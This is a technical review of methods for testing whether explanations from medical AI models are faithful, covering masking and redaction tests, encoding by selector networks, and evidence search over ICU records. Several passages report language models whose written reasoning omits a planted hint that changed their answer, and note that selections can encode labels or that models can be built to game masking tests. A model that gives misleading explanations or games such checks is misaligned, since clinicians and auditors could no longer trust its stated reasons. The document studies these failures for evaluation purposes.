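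Plausibility here means agreement with passages that human coders marked as evidence. For hospital stays, these annotations are "sufficient", meaning that the coders marked enough text to justify a code but not necessarily every mention. If a coder marked Monday's "pneumonia" and the explanation highlights Tuesday's, the explanation scores lower even though the two mentions are interchangeable.

Some developers also use the marked passages in training and penalize the model for attention outside them. This should make the explanations more plausible, but it can't make them faithful by itself. A model could learn to attend to the marked sentence while other copies of the diagnosis still account for most of the prediction. To check for this, a tester would have to hide every mention that supports the code.

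### Transcripts of people describing a picture

Speech transcripts pose a related difficulty because everyone doing the same task uses the same words. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied models that detect dementia from transcripts. The 48 test transcripts, half from people with dementia, came from a standard task in which people describe a drawing of a child stealing cookies.

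The study compared three versions of BERT, each trained five times from different random starting points. The first, DAPF, adds a sentence about the patient's diagnosis to the transcript, with the diagnosis left blank, and predicts the missing word. The second is an ordinary classifier, and the third is an ordinary classifier that also receives the added sentence. DAPF was 83% accurate, compared with 81% for the other two.

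Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used Integrated Gradients to rank the words that pushed each prediction toward dementia. They hid the top-ranked words and recorded the fall in the predicted probability (deletion), then restored them and recorded the rise (insertion). Both numbers should be positive if the ranking is faithful.

| Model | Deletion, top 5% | Deletion, top 50% | Insertion, top 5% | Insertion, top 50% |
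| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPF | 0.008 | −0.032 | −0.019 | −0.092 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Ordinary classifier with the added sentence | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.123 |

For DAPF, restoring the words that supposedly indicate dementia made dementia look less likely. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that its word-level explanations are less faithful than the other two models', although DAPF's internal state at the blank contains more information about the diagnosis.

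The words themselves also raise doubts. Those that pushed DAPF's predictions most strongly toward dementia included "reach", "out", "something" and "cookies", while "okay", "lid" and "curtains" pushed them away. SHAP, which the researchers applied to one of the five DAPF models, agreed with Integrated Gradients on the direction of only 11 of the top 20 words. The two methods gave "cookies" opposite signs, and SHAP also gave opposite signs to "dry" and "drying".

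However, the mask may explain some of DAPF's poor scores. DAPF reads its diagnosis from a mask token. If the tests also used mask tokens to hide words, DAPF received many extra blanks of the kind it normally fills with a diagnosis. This wouldn't affect the other models in the same way. The ordinary classifier's deletion score also shrinks as more words are hidden, from 0.026 to 0.007, although hiding more evidence for dementia should increase it. Perhaps this happens because a transcript full of gaps resembles impaired speech. A control that hides random words would help check this, but the list of test settings doesn't include one.

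The insertion scores are hard to interpret for another reason. In the paper's formula, the insertion test starts with the selected words hidden and then restores them, which would give exactly the same score as deletion. The reported scores differ, so the insertion runs probably began with more of the transcript hidden.

The tests also hide individual occurrences of a word. "Cookie" appears 76 times in 36 of the test transcripts, an average of about two per transcript, so hiding one occurrence often leaves another visible.

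### Redacting what a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models' answers to medical questions depend on the reasons the models write out. The researchers gave 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam, to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and had to support each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word REDACTED, asked the question again and counted the step as causal if the answer changed.

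| Model | Accuracy, full question | Accuracy after redaction | Answer changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 12% | 9% | 2% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 84% | 11% | 8% | 2% |

The last two columns are approximate and are calculated from the paper's other rates. The paper gives Claude's fall in accuracy as 1 point in the main text but 8 points in the appendix. The columns support the appendix figure, since losing about 9 points and regaining about 2 is a net fall of about 7.

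Afolabi and colleagues report that redactions helped more often than they hurt, and take this as a sign that the written reasons are unfaithful. But they compare rates within two groups of very different sizes. For ChatGPT, redaction corrected 31% of the answers that were wrong at first and spoiled 5% of those that were right, but only 8 of the 100 answers were wrong at first. Across all questions, redaction spoiled about twice as many answers as it corrected, and the imbalance was larger for the other two models. Some of the corrections may also be due to chance, because a model that is unsure of its answer may change it when asked again, even without redaction.

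The low rate of changed answers doesn't show that 90% of the steps were made up after the fact. One of the questions describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large vacuoles full of microbes, which together indicate Chediak-Higashi syndrome. Redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the hair, the blood cells, and the next sentence, which says that the baby has been in hospital several times because of "his bacterial infections". A doctor who had used all three clues would give the same answer after losing one of them.

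The word REDACTED may itself be a clue, because it suggests that something important was removed. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which redaction behaved much like other masks, but they don't rule out an effect. They call their result likely evidence of unfaithfulness, not proof, and recommend repeating the test with neutral placeholders. They also note that redacting one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter.

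Exam questions also differ from patient records, which contain copied text, contradictions and many irrelevant details. Exam writers choose details that point to one of five listed answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes the study as workshop-scale and notes that it has no version with free-text answers and none that follows patients over time.

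A separate experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence against the written reasons. The researchers added a false hint to each question, such as "the correct answer is option B". ChatGPT chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanation mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while an automatic phrase search found no mention of it in the other two models' explanations. The models had mostly answered the same questions correctly without the hint, so the tester knows that the hint changed the answer. An explanation that gives only medical reasons for the new answer therefore omits the main reason for it.

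### Repeated runs and larger units

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, 2026) ran a similar test but deleted larger units, whole clinical concepts. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions and named the key concepts behind each answer, and the researchers deleted each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed after 23.3% of deletions, about twice the rate in the redaction study. The researchers conclude that fewer than a quarter of the cited concepts were causal.

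Even that may be too high, because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers also asked every question ten times without deleting anything:

| Model | Answer changed after a deletion | Runs that differed from the usual answer, nothing deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% |
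| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% |

The last column gives the minimum rate at which two runs of the same question disagree. If the deletion runs used the same settings, nearly all of OpenBioLLM's answer changes could be random, while most of MedGemma's probably come from the deletions. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini cites "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept. The case as printed doesn't mention the syndrome, so there was apparently nothing to delete, but the answer changed and the paper counted the concept as causal.

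Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed the answer more often when the model was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). They call this the correctness paradox and attribute it to shortcuts behind the correct answers. Random changes could also explain it, because wrong answers probably have lower confidence, and low-confidence answers change more easily for any reason.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered facts as well as removing them. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, on four sets of medical questions. Some edits changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever", and others swapped "acute" for "chronic" or changed the patient's age or sex. The answer usually stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged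 answer is weak evidence about faithfulness.

For this reason, Xu and colleagues also checked whether the new fact appeared in the written reasoning. In the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits left the answer unchanged and the new fact unmentioned. An omission isn't always a fault, since a doctor explaining a diagnosis also leaves out findings that make no difference. The fault is clearer in some cases, such as when a question about acute mountain sickness was changed to one about the chronic form and Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

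The size of the unit also seems to matter here. Removing one sentence from the question changed the answer in 33% to 72% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 12% for a single quotation in the study by Afolabi and colleagues. But most of the models were much weaker than the three commercial ones, so the size of the unit doesn't explain the whole difference.

Tests on newer models mostly remove steps from the written reasoning and leave the question unchanged. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence of reasoning at a time from 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On 486 MedQA questions, Claude's answer changed less than 2% of the time, compared with 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for the reasoning version of Grok-4. They call reasoning decorative when removing a sentence rarely changes the answer and the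 reasoning doesn't improve accuracy.

They consider the objection that the steps may be redundant, and reject it with a calculation. They argue that if a model had k independent routes to an answer, removing a step would change the answer at most 1/k of the time. GPT-5.4's answers changed only 0.1% of the time on a test of judging whether reviews are positive, so they conclude that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. The calculation is wrong because "at most 1/k" sets an upper limit on the number of routes, not a lower one. In the invented pneumonia record, hiding any one of the three mentions of the diagnosis never changes the prediction, and the same could be true with only two mentions.

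If the model can still see the patient's symptoms in the question, it can work out the answer again after the tester deletes a step from its written reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that shortening or corrupting the reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of their 14 models, and they acknowledge that the models could have solved the question afresh. A stricter test would simultaneously hide all the findings that a model cites, wherever they appear, and compare the result with that of hiding the same number of findings it doesn't cite. It would also repeat the unedited question often enough to show how much the answer varies without any edits.

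## How selected evidence can pass the tests without explaining the prediction

A masking test with a realistic mask and a fair random control can still mislead, because the score also depends on how the evidence was chosen. A developer can try thousands of selections and keep the one that scores best. A network that learns to pick evidence can also encode the answer in its choice, so that the position of a patch reveals the answer even if the patch is blank.

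### Searching for the best score

A developer can calculate comprehensiveness or a sufficiency gap before any test begins, because the calculation needs only the model, the input and a list of selected units. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, therefore ask why anyone would invent an attribution method and then check its score instead of searching for the explanation with the highest score.

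Sometimes no search is necessary, because scoring each word by the effect of removing it automatically gives the best result on a test that removes only the top word. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* makes a similar point about deletion and insertion tests, on which a method that measures the effect of zeroing each feature should in theory score best. This holds only if the features act independently, which the lactate result and the nurse's note in the invented shock model do not.

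Zhou and Shah used a beam search, as Edin and colleagues later did to find the limits of AOPC. Their model labels movie-review sentences, which average 19 words, as positive or negative. The search looked for the word order with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap, both averaged over all numbers of words:

| Words ranked by | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap | Difference |
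| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search, 100 candidates kept | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| Beam search, 1 candidate kept | 0.717 | 0.020 | 0.697 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Even the search that keeps only one candidate beats LIME, and it takes less than a tenth of the time. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already used both scores as search objectives. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method for images directly on deletion and insertion scores.

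### When the score becomes the definition

Zhou and Shah argue that if these scores measure the quality of an explanation, the explanation with the best scores is by definition the best one. Conversely, anyone can turn an attribution method into a metric by measuring how far other explanations are from its output, and the method will then always score best on that metric.

A developer's argument is circular if they search for patches with a small sufficiency gap and then cite the small gap as evidence that the method is more faithful than LIME, or that the model relied on those patches when it processed the full scan. The metric can still be used as a definition without circularity. For example, "These ten patches keep the probability above 0.80 when the rest of the scan is grey" is a checkable statement about a model.

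Selected patches can do much better than random ones even when their content has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a model gives a tumor a probability of 0.80 on the full scan. With only ten of 196 patches visible, its output varies around an average of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.15, whatever the patches show. If the outputs follow a bell curve, the highest from 1,000 selections will be about 0.79. That selection's sufficiency gap is about 0.01, compared with an average of 0.50 for random patches. A search could try many more selections, since there are about 18 quadrillion ways to choose the ten patches.

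Testing on new patients doesn't help either if the search runs afresh for each of them. The check has to use something the search had no access to. Zhou and Shah tried several:

- On other metrics, the results were mixed. The search needed to remove 25.2% of the words to change the label, compared with 28.1% for LIME, but its scores agreed less well than LIME's with the effects of removing single words. These metrics use the same model and the same way of deleting words, so they are only partly independent.
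- When they shuffled the rankings slightly, the search lost comprehensiveness a little faster than the other methods but stayed ahead. In the invented tumor example, swapping a single patch would bring the expected probability back to 0.30.
- They also planted the answer. They assigned labels at random, added or replaced words to match the labels, and retrained the model, so that it had to use the planted words. The search found all the planted words when they were short additions, as LIME did. In the other four setups it was the most precise method once, and at least one other method beat it three times.

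Zhou and Shah conclude that the worry about overfitting is largely unfounded, and they recommend the search. That seems fair for their sentiment model, but the search had no consistent advantage on the planted words, which are the strongest check. They would ultimately judge an explanation by whether it helps people with a task, such as finding a shortcut, which is a different standard from faithfulness.

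Developers could run two similar checks on scans. They could search for patches using a grey fill, then score the selected patches using a fill of healthy-looking tissue. They could also run the same search for "tumor" on healthy scans. If that search often finds ten patches that make the model predict a tumor with high confidence, a small sufficiency gap on a diseased scan is weak evidence that the selected patches explain the prediction.

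### Blank patches that carry the answer

Some systems build the explanation into the prediction. A selector network picks a few units of the input, and a predictor network makes the prediction from those units alone. The selected units therefore seem to explain the prediction faithfully by construction.

Suppose the corners of every scan are blank. The selector processes the whole scan and predicts whether the patient has the disease. It then keeps the blank top-left patch if it predicts disease and the blank bottom-right patch otherwise. A predictor trained on these selections learns which position goes with which diagnosis. If the selector is always right, the system is 100% accurate, even on new patients. Showing the predictor only the selected patch reproduces every prediction exactly, but the doctor gets a blank patch as the explanation.

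An explanation can reveal the prediction through which units it selects, beyond what those units contain. This is called encoding. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show that training the network that selects units together with the network that predicts from them encourages encoding. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes large selections. They prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many units as possible labels, the best solution under this objective selects at most one unit, because the choice of unit can signal the label.

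This also happens in practice. L2X, a method that trains both networks together, recognized handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from one pixel per image, although no single pixel can distinguish ten digits. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that joint training can create a false link between selected text and a label even when the original data contain none.

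### A separately trained evaluator

Jethani and colleagues' test for encoding, EVAL-X, uses a separate network trained on inputs in which each unit has an even chance of being visible, regardless of the input. This network never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn the code. Given the blank top-left patch, it can only return the overall rate of disease, because that patch is blank in everyone. ROAR can miss encoding because its retrained network can learn the code too.

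On the digits, accuracy fell from 96.0% with L2X's own predictor to 11.4% with EVAL-X, about what guessing would achieve. The medical test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. A network given the whole film was 78.0% accurate. L2X's own predictor reached 75.0% from ten selected blocks, but EVAL-X reached 54.0% from the same blocks, which is indistinguishable from guessing with 300 test films.

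Some of this fall may come from the evaluator. It was trained on films with about half of their blocks visible, so a film with only ten was unusual, and the evaluator may have missed some of the information in those blocks. Scoring ten blocks placed along the edges of the heart would show how much of the fall comes from the evaluator.

However, the radiologists' judgments support the same conclusion. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 films by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57. REAL-X, the researchers' own method, which trains its predictor on random subsets, came first, with an average rank of 1.08. Such rankings normally measure plausibility, but here they also tested whether the selections showed enough to evaluators who had never learned the code.

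### When the explanation method knows the diagnosis

Information can also leak into an explanation without a trained selector. SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM explain one class at a time, and a tester may use them to explain the true diagnosis. The method can then favor evidence for that diagnosis and leave out evidence against it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a discharge summary that says the patient "denies chest pain". The predicted chance of readmission might be 55% with the full text but 80% with "denies" hidden.

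A separately trained evaluator was used on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. When the selection methods knew the true label, the evaluator often predicted it better from the top-ranked evidence than from the complete input. Part of a record can't contain more information than the whole, so the choice of evidence had probably leaked the label. Two methods without access to the label also slightly exceeded the full-input score, though by a smaller margin. This would be impossible with a perfect evaluator, so evaluator error explains some of the excess.

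Explaining the predicted class instead prevents this leak on average, but the selected evidence can still make an individual patient's prediction look more certain than it is.

### A definition, and which tests detect encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding as a difference between two probabilities. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

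P(label | values shown, and the method chose these units) ≠ P(label | values shown)

For the blank top-left patch, the probability of disease is 1 on the left and, if half the patients are ill, 0.5 on the right. A method that always shows the same units can't encode information in its choice of units, because that choice never varies.

The definition also covers a less obvious case. Troponin is a blood test for heart injury. Suppose half of patients with chest pain have a raised troponin, and for them a heart scan predicts death or survival with 90% accuracy. For the others, a chest X-ray is equally accurate and the heart scan is irrelevant. Each image looks bad in half the patients, independently of troponin and the other image. A selector that shows only the relevant image seems to work correctly, but its choice reveals the hidden troponin result. A bad heart scan alone implies a 70% risk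 of death, while a bad heart scan that the selector chose implies a 90% risk. Jethani and colleagues and Puli and colleagues both use troponin as a hypothetical example, and the numbers here follow a proof by Puli and colleagues.

Puli and colleagues distinguish two levels of detection. A weak detector never gives its best possible score to an encoding explanation. A strong detector also ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. ROAR isn't even a weak detector. In the troponin example, removing the relevant image from every record leaves only troponin and an irrelevant image, which together predict nothing, so the explanation gets a perfect score. EVAL-X is a weak detector. To get a strong one, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from its score:

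STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × (information about the label in the choice of units, beyond the values shown)

They tested all three on composite pictures in which a colored patch determines whether the upper or the lower animal photograph sets the label, just as troponin determines which image matters. Higher scores are better:

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
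| The color and the relevant animal | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the likely label | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The relevant animal without the color | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

EVAL-X gives the position code a score of −0.69, the same as guessing, so it detects that encoding. But it ranks the other two encoding explanations above the explanation that always shows the lower animal. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69. If the estimates are accurate, a non-encoding explanation cannot score below −0.69.

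A doctor might still prefer to see the relevant image without the troponin result than the same image for every patient. STRIPE-X ranks the fixed choice higher because it penalizes concealment, not because the fixed choice is more useful. STRIPE-X also depends on learned estimates, and Puli and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 20, which magnifies any error in the penalty. They ran no experiments on clinical data.

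They did find encoding in explanations from the language model Llama 3. The model read short reviews containing one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the movie. Each review ended with a sentence that either left the adjectives as they were or gave an instruction to swap them. The prompt included an instruction to select every word that the model had used to make its selection, but in more than 70% of cases the model selected the right adjective and left out the final sentence. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

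Selected evidence can also pass EVAL-X without explaining the prediction. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) chose words from movie reviews only to signal the predicted label. EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate from ten such words, compared with 92.5% for the original model. The drop was below their 10% threshold for detecting encoding. They also show that a developer can build a model that treats masked inputs differently from ordinary ones, so high scores on masking tests can't rule out manipulation.

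### What freezing the predictor leaves open

One remedy is to train the predictor first and freeze it before training the selector, so that the predictor can't learn that a blank top-left patch means disease. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) supports separate training, using simulated data in which one "switch" variable determines which others matter. REAL-X, which trains the networks separately, selected the switch every time. INVASE and L2X, which train them together, selected it in only about 51% and 58% of cases. When these two methods hide the switch only on one side of its threshold, the predictor can infer the side from the replacement value.

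Freezing the predictor doesn't remove the signals it already responds to. The brain MRI model that Sridhar and colleagues tested tends to predict "healthy" when many patches are black. A selector trained on that frozen model could keep a few blank patches for every scan labeled "healthy" and score well on sufficiency. Training the predictor on random subsets before freezing it should prevent this, because it would then predict roughly the overall rate of disease when given only blank patches.

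Even then, a small evidence budget can force the selector to encode. If it can show only one unit in the troponin example, showing the relevant image gives an average EVAL-X score of −0.44, compared with −0.61 for always showing the heart scan and −0.69 for showing troponin alone. The best-scoring choice therefore leaves out troponin. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one unit, it matched the encoding explanation on all of the animal pictures and on at least 80% of their simulated inputs, even though its predictor was trained on random subsets. In tests by Ellinson and colleagues, where REAL-X could select several variables, it found the switch every time. An auditor can therefore raise the budget and check whether evidence such as troponin appears.

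Separate training is also difficult because the predictor has to handle any subset of the input. *Don't be fooled* tried five settings for REAL-X on discharge summaries, and none trained properly. Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but replace hidden values with random draws from the data, which are harder to recognize as replacements than zeros. In simulations, their method typically found the switch every time, but on credit-card data with strongly correlated variables and a switch, 28% to 39% of the variables it selected were irrelevant.

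An evaluator trained on patients' diagnoses tests whether the selected evidence predicts the disease, not whether a hospital's model uses that evidence. Puli and colleagues note that the same approach can explain a model if the evaluator is trained on the model's predictions instead of the true labels. This would be a useful addition to systems such as *Tree-of-Evidence* (2026), which searches intensive-care records for evidence that meets a sufficiency threshold. Its scores might be explained by the search alone, and its choices might depend on findings it leaves out.

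## Selecting evidence across vital signs, notes and imaging

A model that predicts death in intensive care may receive hourly vital signs, blood results, written notes and the findings of a chest X-ray. Hiding five hours of monitoring and hiding five sentences of a note aren't equivalent tests, because an hour can contain dozens of numbers while a sentence may contain a single fact. The same fact can also appear in more than one kind of data. For example, a radiology report may describe fluid in the lungs that the list of X-ray findings already includes.

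### Words and hours on MIMIC-III

In an early study, *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) tested each kind of data separately. They trained models to predict death using data from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. They ranked words in a text-only model (AUROC 0.80) by attention-based scores and time points in a combined model (AUROC 0.83) by Integrated Gradients, then masked the highest-ranked words or time points.

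| What the researchers masked | AUROC, top-ranked | AUROC, random | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 words | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.032 |
| 10 words | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.056 |
| 15 words | 0.734 | 0.799 | 0.065 |
| 5 time points | 0.664 | 0.726 | 0.062 |
| 10 time points | 0.595 | 0.674 | 0.079 |
| 15 time points | 0.585 | 0.632 | 0.047 |

The paper concludes that the time series matters more, because masking it lowered performance more. But masking random time points caused most of the same drop. Hiding a time point removes every measurement taken then, and if the points are an hour apart, 15 of them cover almost a third of the record. The extra drop from masking selected rather than random evidence was about the same for words and time points. The time series and the nursing notes also seem to overlap, since each reached 0.80 alone and combining them reached at most 0.83.

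The study also compared the highlighted words with human judgment. A final-year medical student, whom the paper sometimes calls a physician, marked the passages that supported death or survival in 200 cases. The overlap was very low, with F1 scores between 0.075 and 0.166. Some of the mismatch came from how the passages were marked, so it is weak evidence about the model. The student usually marked a condition once, while the explanation highlighted it wherever it appeared. The student also marked "no melena" (no blood in the stool) where the explanation highlighted only "melena". The highlighted words clearly affected the predictions, but a reader would not have found them convincing.

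### How Tree-of-Evidence builds a selection

*Tree-of-Evidence* searches for one small set of evidence across both kinds of data. The researchers prepare the model in three steps:

1. They divide the first 24 hours of a stay into hourly windows. Each window summarizes all the vital signs and lab values from that hour and includes missingness indicators. They also divide the radiology reports into passages of about three sentences.
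2. They train one predictor on the windows and another on the passages, always with the complete input, and then freeze both.
3. For each predictor they train a small selector network, which learns to score units by how much they help the frozen predictor tell who will die.

To combine the predictors, they add their logits. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and the function σ turns a logit back into a probability:

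p(selection) = σ(logit from the selected hours + logit from the selected passages)

If each predictor alone gives a 0.80 probability of death, the sum gives 0.94.

Hours outside the selection are set to zero, and passages outside it are left out of an average. Because the predictors never train on the selectors' choices, they can't learn an encoding from them. But they also never train on a record with 19 of its 24 hours set to zero, so missingness bias could affect every score. The zeros also overwrite the missingness indicators, so if 1 marks a missing value, a hidden hour looks like one in which staff measured everything.

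The search starts with no evidence. At each step it adds one more unit to each of the best sets found so far, in every possible way, and keeps the eight results with the highest scores:

score = confidence + λ × agreement − μ × number of units

Confidence is the probability that the model, given only the selection, assigns to the class it predicted from the full record. Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between that probability and the one the model assigns to the same class from the full record. The researchers set λ to 1 and μ to 0.05. The search stops when confidence and agreement both reach 0.9, or after ten steps.

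The agreement term is meant to stop the search from favoring evidence that exaggerates the prediction. With λ = 1, it removes the advantage of exaggeration but doesn't penalize it. Suppose the full record gives a 0.70 probability of death. Before the penalty for size, a selection that also gives 0.70 scores 0.70 + 1.00 = 1.70, and a selection that gives 0.95 scores 0.95 + 0.75 = 1.70. A λ above 1 would penalize exaggeration, but the researchers tried only 0 and 1.

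All the sets compared at one step contain the same number of units, so the size penalty does not affect which sets are kept, and only the stopping rule keeps a selection small.

### Five units on MIMIC-IV

The main test is to predict death in hospital for 11,179 stays from MIMIC-IV. The AUROC is 0.806 with the full record and 0.800 with only five selected units. The fidelity error is a sufficiency gap that ignores the sign: the average absolute difference between the predictions from the full record and from the selected units. It is 0.040. Comprehensiveness is 0.111 on the probability scale.

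| How the five units were chosen | AUROC | Fidelity error | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full search | 0.800 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| Search without the agreement term | 0.774 | 0.080 | 0.137 |
| Five highest selector scores, no search | 0.774 | 0.081 | 0.136 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.039 | not reported |
| LIME | 0.695 | 0.171 | not reported |

Taking the five units with the highest selector scores gives better comprehensiveness than the search but twice the fidelity error. To see how this can happen, suppose the model predicts a 0.70 risk of death from a patient's full record, which contains two alarming hours and many reassuring ones. It predicts 0.90 from the two alarming hours alone and 0.35 when they are hidden, so selecting them gives a fidelity error of 0.20 and a comprehensiveness of 0.35. With one alarming and one reassuring hour, it might predict exactly 0.70 from those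 hours alone and 0.60 when they are hidden, for an error of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.10. The mixed pair represents the full record better, but it leaves out one of the two hours that would show a doctor why the risk is high.

The table also shows that without the agreement term, the search does no better than the simple ranking on any of the three measures. The improvement in fidelity therefore comes from optimizing directly for the measure that the researchers then report, so it provides little evidence that the selected hours explain the original prediction.

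SHAP isn't designed to minimize fidelity error in this way, but it matches the search with five units and beats it with ten (0.024 for SHAP against 0.035 for the search). The search clearly beats SHAP only at very small budgets, such as a single unit (0.096 for the search against 0.123 for SHAP). These results contradict the claim in *Tree-of-Evidence* that the search has the lowest fidelity error at every budget. This may be partly because the search's score doesn't penalize exaggeration, since a search that minimized fidelity error directly should be hard to beat.

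A comprehensiveness of 0.111 is difficult to judge because the researchers report no figure for randomly chosen units. It also rises slowly as the tester hides more units. Hiding 24 selected units, out of at most 44 that the search considers, lowers the model's confidence by only 0.161 on average. This may be because most of these patients survive, and a prediction of survival may hardly change whatever the tester hides. Separate figures for patients predicted to die would be more informative.

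The close match in AUROC can also hide large changes in individual patients' predicted risks. On eICU, a database from 208 American hospitals, the AUROC was 0.808 with five units and 0.822 with the full record. The patients stayed in roughly the same order, but their predicted risks moved by about 12 percentage points on average (a fidelity error of 0.124).

### The X-ray and ECG that stay visible

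The model also receives findings from the latest chest X-ray, as a list of labels, and machine measurements from the latest ECG. The search never selects or hides these inputs. The researchers treat them as fixed context because they think the inputs describe the patient's underlying condition, and they don't want the search to use its budget on evidence that doesn't change. But an X-ray can also show an acute problem, such as sudden fluid in the lungs.

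Any hour of vital signs that the search finds sufficient is sufficient together with the X-ray and the ECG. Both predictors receive the X-ray and ECG findings, so these count twice in the sum of logits. If an X-ray finding alone made each predictor give a 0.80 probability of death, the combined model would give 0.94 before the search had selected anything. Any selection that didn't lower this probability would then look sufficient, and hiding it would barely change the prediction.

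The effect may be smaller than this. A version of the model that used only the notes reached an AUROC of just 0.559. If that version kept the X-ray and ECG findings, as the equations for the notes predictor imply, those findings can't have contributed much to its accuracy. But a model can rely on evidence that doesn't improve its predictions, and the hourly predictor may use the findings differently.

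The missing test would be easy to run because the model has separate indicators for whether a patient has had an X-ray and an ECG. A tester could clear an examination's findings and its indicator together, giving the model the kind of input it received in training for patients without that examination. Reporting the AUROC and fidelity error for an empty selection would also show how much the fixed findings contribute on their own.

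### A note that doesn't support the prediction

Two example patients show how the search is meant to adapt. Patient A has a predicted risk of death of 0.0005. A single hour of vital signs gives a sufficiency of 0.998, and the search stops. Patient B has a predicted risk of 0.861. The search first selects eight hours of vital signs, which bring sufficiency to 0.840. It then adds a passage from a radiology report that describes fluid in the lungs and suggests volume overload, and sufficiency falls to 0.833. Another passage leaves sufficiency unchanged, and the search ends after ten steps.

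The researchers say that the model used the notes because the vital signs can't fully explain its prediction, and they argue that the passage puts the vital signs into a clinical context. A doctor might well find that the passage makes the explanation more plausible. But adding it made the selection slightly worse at supporting the prediction, so these figures are no evidence that the passage contributed to the high predicted risk.

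The search adds a unit at every step until it meets the thresholds or reaches the limit, so it had to add something. The "plateau" at 0.840 may reflect the model's own uncertainty. If sufficiency in this example is the probability of death given the selected evidence, as seems likely, eight hours of data had already come within about 0.02 of the full prediction of 0.861. To reach the threshold of 0.9, the search would have needed evidence that made the model more confident than the whole record did.

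The design also rules out the kind of interaction between sources that motivates the method. *Tree-of-Evidence* gives the example of a medication order in a note that explains a sudden drop in blood pressure. A model that adds two separate logits can't represent this relationship, because a passage shifts the total logit by the same amount whatever the vital signs are. The passage would also give the model little new information if the list of X-ray findings already included fluid in the lungs.

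### Searches that run out of steps

The researchers suggest that a difficult search is a warning that the prediction may be wrong. On MIMIC-IV, the search ran out of steps for 30.2% of false positives (patients wrongly predicted to die) but 7.2% of true positives. On eICU, the figures were 7.3% and 0.3%.

Wrong predictions usually have lower confidence than correct ones, and low confidence can itself make the search run out of steps. As written, the stopping rule requires the prediction from the selected evidence to have a confidence of at least 0.90 and to differ from the full prediction by at most 0.10. If a patient's full prediction has a confidence below 0.80, no selection can meet both conditions. The paper doesn't compare exhausted searches with the model's confidence, so they may add nothing to what confidence already shows. Comparing true and false positives with similar predicted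 risks would show whether they do. Even if exhausted searches add information, using them to flag errors would miss 92.7% of the false positives on eICU.

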